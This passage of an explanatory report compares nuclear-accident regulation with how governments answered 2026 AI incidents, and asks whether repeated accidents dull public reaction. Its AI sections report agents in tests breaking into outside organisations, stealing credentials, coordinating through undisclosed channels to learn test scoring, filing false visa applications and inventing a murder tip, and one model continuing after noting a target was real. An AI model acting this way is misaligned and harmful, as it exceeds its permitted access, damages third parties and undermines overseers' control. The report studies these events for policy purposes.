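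Equipment lasted better, because an operator that has already bought portable pumps, stronger vents and water-level gauges saves little by removing them, and doing so could ruin it in the next accident. Peer review lasted partly because it is cheap and partly because operators want to watch one another. WANO still reviews plants on the schedule it tightened in 2011. The operators' institutes still compare workers' radiation doses at each plant, which will press existing operators to keep doses low whatever the NRC decides. The treaties also survived, though they require so little that few governments have had a reason to weaken them.

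New reactors do not have this protection. Their owners have not yet bought the equipment, and the rules that the NRC is loosening apply most directly to new reactors. Some of these owners may be companies that have never run a reactor. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which supports most of the reforms, has asked the NRC to add safeguards for public health before it completes them.

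## The AI incidents of 2026 and what governments did

In the summer of 2026, AI companies began to report accidents, while American officials were loosening reactor rules partly to supply the data centers those companies use with electricity. Most of the accidents involved AI agents, programs built on a language model that carry out long tasks on a computer without a person approving each step. During tests, agents got into the computers of organisations that had no part in the tests. Nobody reported an injury, and most of the victims noticed nothing until the AI company told them.

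### Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and the data for training them. Between 11 and 13 July, agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills and reached the systems that run its live service. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

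METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, published its own findings in August 2026 in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* About 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the main aim was to learn how the test's scoring worked.

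In an August article quoted in Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026), OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout*, independent investigators reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also communicated through more than ten websites that the company had not disclosed.

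### What Anthropic found in its own tests

The attack led Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. The search began on 23 July, and within a day the company had found three break-ins, the earliest from April. Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests had believed that the test machines were cut off from the internet, and the models had been told so in their instructions.

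In the first case, Claude Opus 4.7 took passwords and similar credentials from a company that happened to share a name with the fictional target of a test, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software on a public site for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's systems. In the third, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

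Anthropic told the organisations on 27 July. The two that it could reach that day had noticed nothing.

The seriousness of the breaches depends partly on how the models responded to signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that it had reached a real system, but it continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility and wrongly dismissed it, while the unreleased model stopped. Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the newest model behaved best, but warned that three cases are not an experiment. It described the breaches as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. By September, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, Anthropic was most concerned about the recklessness of Mythos 5.

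That second report, published on 9 September, added a fourth break-in, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into another organisation's system. The July search had missed a batch of records. Anthropic then scanned a wider set, used Claude to review the 9.2 million records flagged in the first stage, and found no other case as serious. It also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. The agreement allows Anthropic employees to share confidential information. This access matters because, as at Chernobyl, the first account of each breach came from the organisation responsible for it.

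### Medicare, visas and a murder inquiry

In June an OpenAI agent assigned to collect Australian public health data got into three government websites, including a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that it opened private files containing general Medicare data as well as public information. OpenAI noticed in August but told the Australian government only in September, through a low-level public email inbox, about a week after its chief executive had met the deputy prime minister. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the effect on privacy minor and said there was no sign the agent had obtained citizens' personal data, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*.

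On 8 October Anthropic told American officials that one of its models had filed 20 visa applications on the State Department's live website. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had hacked its systems. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), citing a State Department official, dates 19 of the applications to August 2025 and one to May 2026, while HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates all 20 to 2026. If the earlier date is right, the first applications went unreported for over a year.

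Anthropic disclosed a stranger case at the same time. On 18 July a Claude model came across a website asking for tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, invented a sighting near the scene and submitted it. A spam filter stopped the message before detectives saw it. Anthropic found the false tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The company said the cases had minimal real-world effect, but cut off live internet access in all its internal tests until it could be sure of detecting such behaviour.

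| When | Whose agents | Who was affected | When outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 or 2026, and May 2026 | Anthropic | US State Department: 20 false visa applications | 8 October 2026 |
| January 2026 | Anthropic | An unnamed organisation: access to its system | Public in September |
| From April | Anthropic | Three organisations: stolen credentials, access to live data | 27 July |
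| June | OpenAI | Australian government websites: access to private files | September |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI | Hugging Face: access to its live systems | 16 July, from the victim itself |
| 18 July | Anthropic | Philadelphia police: an invented murder tip | 7 October |

Nearly all the known cases come from American companies, though this may be partly because companies elsewhere disclose less. In October a group of researchers reported a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent seeking information from a map app. Tencent's AI division acknowledged "unintended web-browsing behavior" but found no deliberate targeting. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026), thinks Chinese laboratories are afraid to disclose anything that might hurt their reputations.

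The largest disruption to daily life came from defending against AI. In November, American air travel halted nationwide, Microsoft's email service failed and the National Security Agency's network went down for a time. *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, attributes the outages to the installation of patches for software weaknesses that AI tools had found. The Straits Times' *Trump ousts cyber director after tech outages spark criticism* reports that the head of American intelligence described them as separate faults linked to maintenance and technical changes, with no coordinated attack behind them. The two explanations are compatible, since a patch is a technical change. The White House replaced its cyber director that week.

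### Which responses bind anyone

Governments answered these events in very different legal forms. Some of the rules were already in force when the agents reached Hugging Face.

| Measure | Legal force | State at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU duty to report serious incidents | Binding | In force since August 2025 |
| California's incident reporting law | Binding | In force since January 2026 |
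| California's lawsuit against OpenAI | Enforcement of existing law | Newly filed |
| California's emergency shutdown power | Proposed | Needs new legislation |
| Australia's 18 recommendations | Proposed | Accepted by the government; standards due by the end of the year |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Signed in September |
| US task force's demand for disclosure | Unclear; no stated penalty | Issued in October |
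| US–China incident channel | Political agreement | Agreed in September; details undecided |

### What existing law required

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and a death or injury results;
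- a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning, roughly, that a single event kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage;
- the developer loses control of a model and a death or injury results;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and did no known damage on that scale, which rules out the first three. Whether the fourth applies is debatable. The agents communicated through channels that OpenAI had not approved, but that may not amount to deceiving the developer, and an attack on a website may not show a higher risk of catastrophe. The law also exempts deception that a test is designed to bring out. So OpenAI had a reasonable case that it owed the state no report. Legislators in 2025 would have expected an AI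 disaster to involve casualties, but the first incidents were break-ins.

The European Union's AI Act imposes a broader reporting duty. Since August 2025, companies offering the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Under the Act, these include deaths, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, adds deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

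On that reading, an attack like the one on Hugging Face looks reportable. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they go on the market. Several of the incidents happened in testing, and at least one involved an unreleased model. Until the Commission or a court settles the point, a company could argue that it has no duty to report before a model is on the market. The Commission could not fine these companies until August 2026, after the attack.

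Australia had no law requiring AI incidents to be reported. The agent that got into the Medicare portal broke no current law, according to HeadTopics, and the federal police didn't investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime.

Governments can still sue a company under existing law. In the week of 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by operating without proper safeguards and monitoring. If he wins, the ruling would establish some duty of care when testing agents, without a new statute. The case could take years, and a settlement might not establish any such duty.

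### Promises and demands in Washington

The United States has no general federal law on the safety of AI models. President Trump's June executive order was meant to let officials see more of new models before release. Sean Cairncross, the cyber director Trump later replaced, put it into effect. The order followed alarm in the spring over the hacking abilities of Mythos, so the federal response had begun before the summer's breaches.

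On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force, so a company that drops its auditor will face only embarrassment.

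A few days later Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, which also includes officials responsible for consumer protection, federal personnel and defence technology. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. On 9 October, the day after Anthropic reported the visa applications, the force told companies to disclose incidents immediately, cooperate with the authorities, repair any harm and prevent a repeat, and said this process was "not optional".

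PJ Media, a conservative outlet, pointed out that the statement named no penalty for a company that stays silent. The statement may still have some effect, because the force described the visa applications and related cases as unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems, and fraud against the government is already a crime. A company might rather report early than find out whether prosecutors would apply that law to a program. But the force did not define an incident, so each company will decide for itself what counts as one.

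A group of House members wrote to Anthropic asking for information about the July disclosures and did not get everything it wanted. In a follow-up letter published by Rep. Casar's office, the members called the company's unwillingness to answer "deeply concerning". They pointed out that the earliest of the three breaches had gone unnoticed for about three months and that Anthropic had begun its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure. They also wrote that nothing in the company's reply suggested that its own systems would ever have caught the breaches.

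That criticism is fair, and Anthropic largely concedes it, saying that watching the tests as they ran would have exposed the problem sooner. A letter cannot compel an answer, but Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November, and from January their committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas. Passing a law will be harder. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, but Trump could veto even a much milder bill.

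### Australia's eighteen recommendations

The Medicare breach was small, but it led to the widest set of proposals from any national government. A parliamentary inquiry that had begun in August, before the government knew of the breach, sent Albanese its early advice on 12 October. The committee, which included members of both main parties, wanted independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had apologised to the inquiry and said his company would support mandatory reporting, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

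The government's own rapid review followed on 10 November. Albanese accepted all 18 of its recommendations and announced a new AI safety regulator that could evaluate models and impose significant penalties. Six obligations for developers are under consideration:

- maintaining safety controls while building and running a model
- identifying and managing serious risks
- telling the government promptly about incidents
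- allowing independent assessments
- publishing a safety framework
- keeping up with changes to standards and rules

Officials are also studying a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm, which a developer could commit if its model did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. The offence is meant to close the gap exposed by the Medicare case, where a program did things that would raise questions of criminal law if a person had done them. According to HeadTopics, Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "did not know the computer was loaded".

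Australia's plans for AI incident reporting are less settled than press reports suggested. Recommendation 3, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". By accepting it in full, the government committed only to considering the idea. The published review creates no new duty and sets no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes. Albanese went further in public, saying that national standards due by the end of the year would set out how companies must report. Australians can read the review's recommendations but not its findings, which the government did not publish.

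Under the plan, companies that report breaches promptly are expected to receive some protection from penalties. Most victims of the 2026 breaches noticed nothing, so a company that finds such a breach can often keep it secret. Punishing every honest report would discourage companies from looking for breaches, but too much protection would let companies with poor safeguards avoid penalties just by reporting quickly.

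### Emergency shutdown powers in California

On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom published California's proposals, which he had commissioned from a panel of experts in a September executive order. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026), which draws on the governor's own release, the state rather than the companies would set baseline safety standards, and independent testers would check models during training, development and use. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

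The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan gives the fullest account of the shutdown power in *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. The developer would have to contain a problem first. The state would step in only if there were a grave danger, such as a threat to life or a major cyberattack, and the company could not or would not act. A shutdown order would stay in force while the company challenged it in court. Companies would have to plan with their cloud providers how to stop training, disable agents and restrict access. Outside specialists would test those plans regularly and check that a model could not resist the shutdown or copy itself to other servers.

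The panel acknowledged that models already running on independent servers would be hard to switch off. A shutdown power therefore works better against a model that only its developer runs than against one that people have downloaded. A shutdown order could have worked in every incident in the table above, because each involved a company testing its own agents. In most of them, however, the order would have come months too late because nobody knew about the breach.

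The proposed reporting deadlines have a similar weakness. Developers would have to report most incidents to the state within 48 hours instead of 15 days, while the deadline for imminent catastrophic risks would stay at 24 hours. Under the present law, the clock starts when the developer discovers the incident. If that stays the same, the state would have learned of a case like the Medicare breach several weeks earlier under a 48-hour rule, because OpenAI knew in August. The rule would not have helped with Anthropic's April break-in, which the company announced within a week of finding it. The requirement for independent testing is more useful in such cases, because it gives someone other than the developer a reason to look for incidents.

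Shorter deadlines would also achieve little unless the legislature widened the definition of a reportable incident, because the existing definition excluded Hugging Face. None of the recommendations is law. Newsom's term ends in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, says he will work with the legislature to enact them.

In September, the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks...*, 2026). The committee cannot make law, and the government's AI update a week earlier listed no bill on the most powerful models.

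### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Beijing had already confirmed in May that China and the US would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*). At a summit in Washington in September, Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed to set up a direct channel for AI incidents. The White House's account of the agreement (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026) was similar to the Chinese foreign ministry's. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, who leads the talks with China, said on 10 November that each side should be able to alert the other to serious incidents. He also expected the two to compare how they test models before release (The Standard, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

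If AI agents from an American laboratory got into the control systems of a Chinese power company during a test, Beijing would see an intrusion from the United States and have no quick way to tell whether it was an accident or an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, makes this argument for a channel between the two governments and calls a hotline a step in the right direction.

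Much about the channel remains undecided. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in the same article whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would handle alerts on each side. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that neither government has said what would happen after an alert. The 1986 nuclear notification treaty was also vague about thresholds, but it listed what a state had to report and to whom.

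The channel is also weak on the American side, because a government can pass on only what it knows, and in 2026 the authorities usually learned of an incident when a company chose to tell them. OpenAI took weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach after noticing it, and a hotline between governments would not have sped this up. Such a channel depends on companies having a duty to report incidents to their own government. The United States has no such duty beyond the Super Intelligence Force's demand and state laws.

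Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and announced no major breakthrough. The Chinese summary of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", but he did not say what these would be. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that this was a new position for Trump, who had insisted that regulation would hold American companies back.

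Bessent also said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported at the end of November that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it. The governments have not said which actions count as major. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at a summit in Miami. Chan, the Brookings researcher, thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

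### Rules that loosened in the same year

Some rules and promises weakened during 2026. On 27 July, eleven days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, an EU law took effect that postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and medical devices. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties will now apply from December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, before the summer's events, and the attack did not stop it. The law kept the reporting duty for general-purpose models and added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

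In February, Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company thinks it needs as its models become more capable. Earlier versions had committed it to pause development if those safeguards were not ready. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company will no longer pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone hands the lead to a less careful one. The difficulty is that competition, which makes companies hurry, also becomes a reason not to pause. A month before the change, Anthropic's model had broken into another organisation's system, but the company did not yet know this.

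The American government has also opposed international rules throughout. Trump has said that the United States rejects "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA. He seems willing to make a deal with Xi but not to accept a body or treaty that could judge American companies. The joint guardrails, whatever they turn out to be, would leave each government to supervise its own laboratories. At the Shenzhen summit he called the technology "almost completely good" and added, "we have to watch it".

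## Do repeated accidents make people stop reacting?

Between July and October 2026 the American public learned of a new AI incident every few weeks. If people react less to each one, safety rules could stop tightening. But a run of incidents could also convince people that something worse is coming.

### Why attention might fade or grow

The economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). At first only experts know much about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people are briefly confident that the country can solve the problem. After that they learn what a solution would require, often of them. Some lose heart, others get bored, and a newer problem replaces it in the news. Downs expected attention to stay above its original level, because the agencies and programmes that governments create during the alarm go on working.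 He also thought that an old problem could occasionally recapture public interest, but he did not predict how strongly.

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in a 1987 article that the effect of an accident depends on what people think it reveals. A train crash that kills many passengers may change little because people understand trains, but a small accident in an unfamiliar technology can have far larger effects if people take it as a sign of worse to come. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) recounts that Slovic's subjects rated nuclear power as dreaded and unknown, and saw its risk as uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and likely to affect future generations. If Slovic is right, a second accident should frighten people more than the first as long as they still find the technology mysterious.

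Downs and Slovic wrote about the public, but the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied insiders in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her account of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The shuttle's designers had expected that hot gas would never damage the rubber seals in its booster rockets, but on some early flights it did. After each of these flights, engineers examined the damage, found reasons to think it acceptable, and let the next launch go ahead. Over several years, damage that would have alarmed them at the start came to seem normal. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. It can happen without anyone breaking a rule, and it affects the people who know the most, because only they see the small faults that don't lead to accidents.

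### Insiders at reactors

Vaughan's theory fits some of the reactor history, such as the hole that workers found in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse in 2002. Crews had seen boric acid deposits on the lid during earlier refuelling stops and had left some of them there. Rust-coloured dust kept clogging the filters of an air monitor, and staff responded by changing the filters every other day instead of about once a month. Small acid leaks were common at plants of this type, so signs of serious corrosion looked like a routine maintenance problem. The theory explains little about Three Mile Island, where most engineers had never heard of the earlier valve failures and so could not have got used to them.

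The officials at Fukushima, by contrast, had not lived through a series of small floods. According to a 2016 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, people had asked regulators in Japan and elsewhere, sometimes repeatedly, to require precautions against the kinds of events that happened at Fukushima. The regulators declined because they thought such events were impossible or too unlikely. A long quiet period can evidently make insiders complacent too.

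After each of the major accidents, plant operators agreed to inspect one another more. So people in the industry seem to stop reacting because of minor faults and uneventful years rather than disasters.

### Opinion polls after each accident

CBS News has asked Americans since the 1970s whether they approve of building more nuclear plants, and its polls provide the best run of comparable figures for the United States. In July 1977, 69 percent approved. Approval was 46 percent just after Three Mile Island and 34 percent after Chernobyl. It had recovered to 57 percent by 2008, then fell to 43 percent in the two weeks after the tsunami at Fukushima.

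The largest drop, 23 points, came after Three Mile Island. This could suggest that people reacted less to later accidents, but Three Mile Island was also the only one of the three in the United States. The drop after Chernobyl is hard to measure because public opinion had already shifted since 1979. CNAS's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), an article from a Washington research institute, puts opposition to expanding nuclear power at nearly two thirds by 1984. Most of the decline from 46 to 34 percent may therefore have come before Chernobyl.

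Measured support for nuclear power also depends a good deal on the wording of the question, since people can accept existing reactors without wanting more. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, an essay on a history of reactor safety, puts American support for nuclear power at 70 to 80 percent in the early 1970s, while CNAS says only that more than half of Americans then supported its expansion.

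American support for nuclear energy recovered quickly after Fukushima. Gallup found 57 percent in favour of using it in early March 2011, days before the tsunami, and the same share a year later. Support then fell to 44 percent in 2016, when fuel was cheap and there had been no new accident, and rose to 61 percent in 2025. Ordinary changes in the energy market therefore probably moved American opinion over these years at least as much as the triple meltdown in Japan did.

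In Japan, public support for nuclear power took about twelve years to recover after the Fukushima accident. *In the Shadow of Tomioka*, written in October 2014, describes public opposition as still powerful, and the Kleinman Center's *why some nations choose nuclear power* reports some softening about five years after the accident. In polls by the Asahi newspaper, supporters of restarting reactors first became a majority in February 2023, after a year of very high fuel prices. Germans changed their minds at about the same speed. In April 2023, as the last three reactors closed, 59 percent of respondents in a poll for the broadcaster ARD said closing them was wrong.

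Italy and Belgium are the clearest evidence that people don't stop reacting, because both countries responded to two distant accidents 25 years apart. After Chernobyl, Italians voted against nuclear power, and in 1988 Belgium suspended work on a fifth reactor at its Doel plant. By 2011 the Belgian government was discussing whether to repeal its phase-out law. In a study of attitudes to nuclear risk, Franchino writes that Fukushima abruptly stopped these discussions, and that Italy's second vote on nuclear power, held that year, was the first Italian referendum since 1995 to reach the turnout needed for a valid result.

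Governments elsewhere continued with nuclear power. The number of reactors being built, planned or proposed worldwide rose from 547 before Fukushima to 558 a year later, according to *In the Shadow of Tomioka*, although many proposed reactors never get built. Differences between countries therefore explain the reactions better than the order of the accidents does. People reacted longest in countries where the accidents happened, and some governments that badly needed electricity hardly changed their plans.

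### Did reactor building fall by 72 percent, then by 90?

Writers who warn of an AI disaster often cite the decline in reactor construction after nuclear accidents. CNAS, for example, writes that "statistical analysis" links Three Mile Island to a 72 percent decline in reactor construction worldwide, and that countries were more than 90 percent less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl. It does not name a study. The source is probably Fuhrmann's *Splitting Atoms* (2012), though its abstract does not give the two percentages. The paper covers 129 countries from 1965 to 2000 and concludes that major accidents substantially reduce the probability of construction.

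Csereklyei describes Fuhrmann's method as a logit model, which estimates the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. Here the outcome is whether a country builds. In simplified form,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A + \beta_2 X,$$

where $p$ is the probability that a country builds in a given year, $A$ switches from 0 to 1 when the accident happens, and $X$ stands for everything else the researcher includes, such as a country's wealth and its dependence on imported energy. The accident multiplies the odds, $p/(1-p)$, by $e^{\beta_1}$.

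If the 72 percent refers to odds, then $e^{\beta_1}$ is 0.28. A country with a 10 percent chance of building in some year would drop to about 3 percent, close to a 72 percent fall, but a country with a 50 percent chance would drop to 22 percent, a fall of only 56 percent. Whether or not the figure refers to odds, the result concerns how likely a country was to build, so a country that starts one reactor counts the same as one that starts six. CNAS correctly describes the Chernobyl result as a change in likelihood, but it describes the Three Mile Island result as a change in the amount of construction.

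The larger problem is that $A$ also captures the effect of anything else that changed at about the same time and is missing from $X$. Csereklyei dates the worldwide fall in construction starts to 1977, two years before Three Mile Island, when high interest rates and weaker demand for electricity were already hurting large power stations. Energy Transition puts the peak of new construction in 1976 and the peak of cancellations in 1978. According to Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, 40 percent of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. A model that compares the years before and after 1979 would therefore overstate the accident's effect by including part of a decline that was already under way.

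Csereklyei's study measured the generating capacity of the reactors that 31 countries started to build each year from 1965 to 2009. She controlled for the countries' energy consumption and for the tendency of countries already building reactors to keep building them. She found no worldwide effect from Three Mile Island. Chernobyl did reduce construction, but in some regions the effect wore off after ten to thirty years. Her result for Three Mile Island has a weakness because, for lack of data, she left out nearly all the plants that companies abandoned during construction after the accident. Most of these were American projects begun before 1979, so leaving them out understates construction before the accident and can hide part of the decline.

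Brutschin, Cherp and Jewell (2021), in *Failing the formative phase*, examined the narrower question of when each of 79 countries connected its first sizeable reactor to the grid. Fast growth in electricity demand raised the odds more than tenfold, and accidents played only a minor role. They argue that by the early 1990s almost every country that both wanted reactors and could build them already had some. But they counted an accident as having an effect only in the year it happened and the two years after. Reactors usually take longer than that to build, so if Chernobyl deterred a government in 1986, the effect on grid connections would appear in their main data years later, if at all. They also ran a version based on the start of construction, which partly addresses this problem. A study of first reactors also cannot detect the effect in the United States, which had connected its first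 long before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

| Study | What it measured | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | Whether a country built, 1965–2000 | Large fall | Large fall |
| Csereklyei | Capacity of the reactors started, 1965–2009 | No worldwide effect | Fall, fading in some regions after 10–30 years |
| Brutschin and colleagues | Date of a country's first sizeable reactor, 1950–2018 | Minor | Minor |

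Raw counts of new reactors don't settle whether people stop reacting to repeated accidents. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* reports that about 20 new reactors a year came online in the 15 years before Chernobyl, and four a year five years after it. But most reactors due to open in 1991 would have had to be started before the accident, so much of that drop reflects decisions companies had made by 1986.

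Three Mile Island probably ended an American reactor-building programme that was already collapsing, and had much less effect abroad. Chernobyl reduced construction in many countries, though nobody has established by how much. The effect was larger after the second accident, the opposite of what we would expect if people were becoming numb, but Chernobyl was also a far worse accident.

Fukushima is a third test. *Nuclear Inertia* (Fuhrmann, April 2011) said it might be premature to expect the accident to reduce reactor construction. By 2012 Fuhrmann doubted there would be any real revival, because his model showed that accidents most deter democracies and countries new to nuclear power. Since then, the United Arab Emirates, Belarus, Bangladesh, Turkey and Egypt have all started building their first reactors. This counts against his finding about newcomers but not his finding about democracies,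 since none of the five is a secure democracy.

### What Americans thought about AI before and after the incidents

Polls on AI measure at least three things that people often confuse: whether respondents worry about AI, whether they want the government to regulate it, and whether the issue would decide their vote. In 2026 these changed in quite different ways.

Worry about AI was widespread before the summer and has barely changed since. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, about the same share of American voters feared losing control of AI in October 2026 as in August 2025. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published at the end of September, found that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in its March poll. That figure could have risen further, so the break-ins seem to have convinced few people who were not already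 worried.

One reason may be that the incidents were not the kind most people fear. When Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. Even so, 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. This resembles the dread of reactors that Slovic found, although Americans had not lived through an AI accident that hurt anyone.

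Demand for rules was already high and rose a little. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66 percent wanted more regulation in October, up six points from December 2025. Navigator works mainly for progressive groups, but its October poll found majorities among Republicans (61 percent) and independents (56 percent) as well as Democrats (74 percent). In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), based on a survey in the last week of September, found that 64 percent held that view and 8 percent thought development was too slow.

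How far people say they would go in restricting AI depends on the question. Quinnipiac found that 30 percent favoured stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a survey two weeks earlier, reports that very few people wanted to stop AI completely, and that most wanted to slow it down while staying ahead of China. The answers are compatible, since a conditional pause is much easier to support than a ban. Neither question asked people to give anything up, and Downs thought that enthusiasm fades when people learn what they would have to sacrifice.

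The largest change was in the priority people gave AI. Navigator asks Americans to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share who included AI was 7 percent in December 2025, 11 percent in August 2026, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in October. Inflation and the cost of living stood at 61 percent. If each new incident had bored people more than the last, the share for AI should have levelled off. But an election campaign and public warnings about rogue agents filled the same weeks, and monthly polls are not enough to separate their effects from those of the incidents. Downs would also expect a rise like this early in a cycle, so it is too soon to rule out a later fall.

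The incidents seem to have mattered little to American voters on 3 November. In CNN's exit poll, as reported in The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026), 39 percent of voters named the economy as their top concern and 32 percent named democracy, followed by immigration, health care, foreign policy and crime. The six shares add up to 100 percent, so AI was evidently not on the list, and the poll cannot show how many voters would have picked it.

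AI did become an election issue through data centers. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that more than half of voters called AI data centers a major factor, though not the most important one. Large majorities opposed having one in their community, and most of these opponents voted for Democrats. CBS polling earlier in the year had traced the opposition to worries about the environment and local resources, which are unrelated to agents breaking into computers. The two subjects are still somewhat connected, since voters who expected AI to do more harm than good were also more opposed to data centers.

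Voters who wanted stricter rules on AI also had no obvious party to choose. In AP-NORC's poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent thought neither party would do a good job. A similar gap between opinion and votes existed for a time after Three Mile Island, when Americans turned against new reactors but did not elect a government that promised to close the existing ones.

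Polls cannot measure normalization inside the AI companies. Anthropic's search of its test records found no other case as serious as its four break-ins, which suggests that it found lesser ones. Vaughan's theory implies that those lesser cases deserve attention. If engineers come to see small escapes as normal agent behavior in tests, they will be the first to stop reacting. So far the companies' public conduct suggests that they are still reacting, since Anthropic cut off live internet access in its internal tests after finding the false murder tip.

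### An illustrative sum

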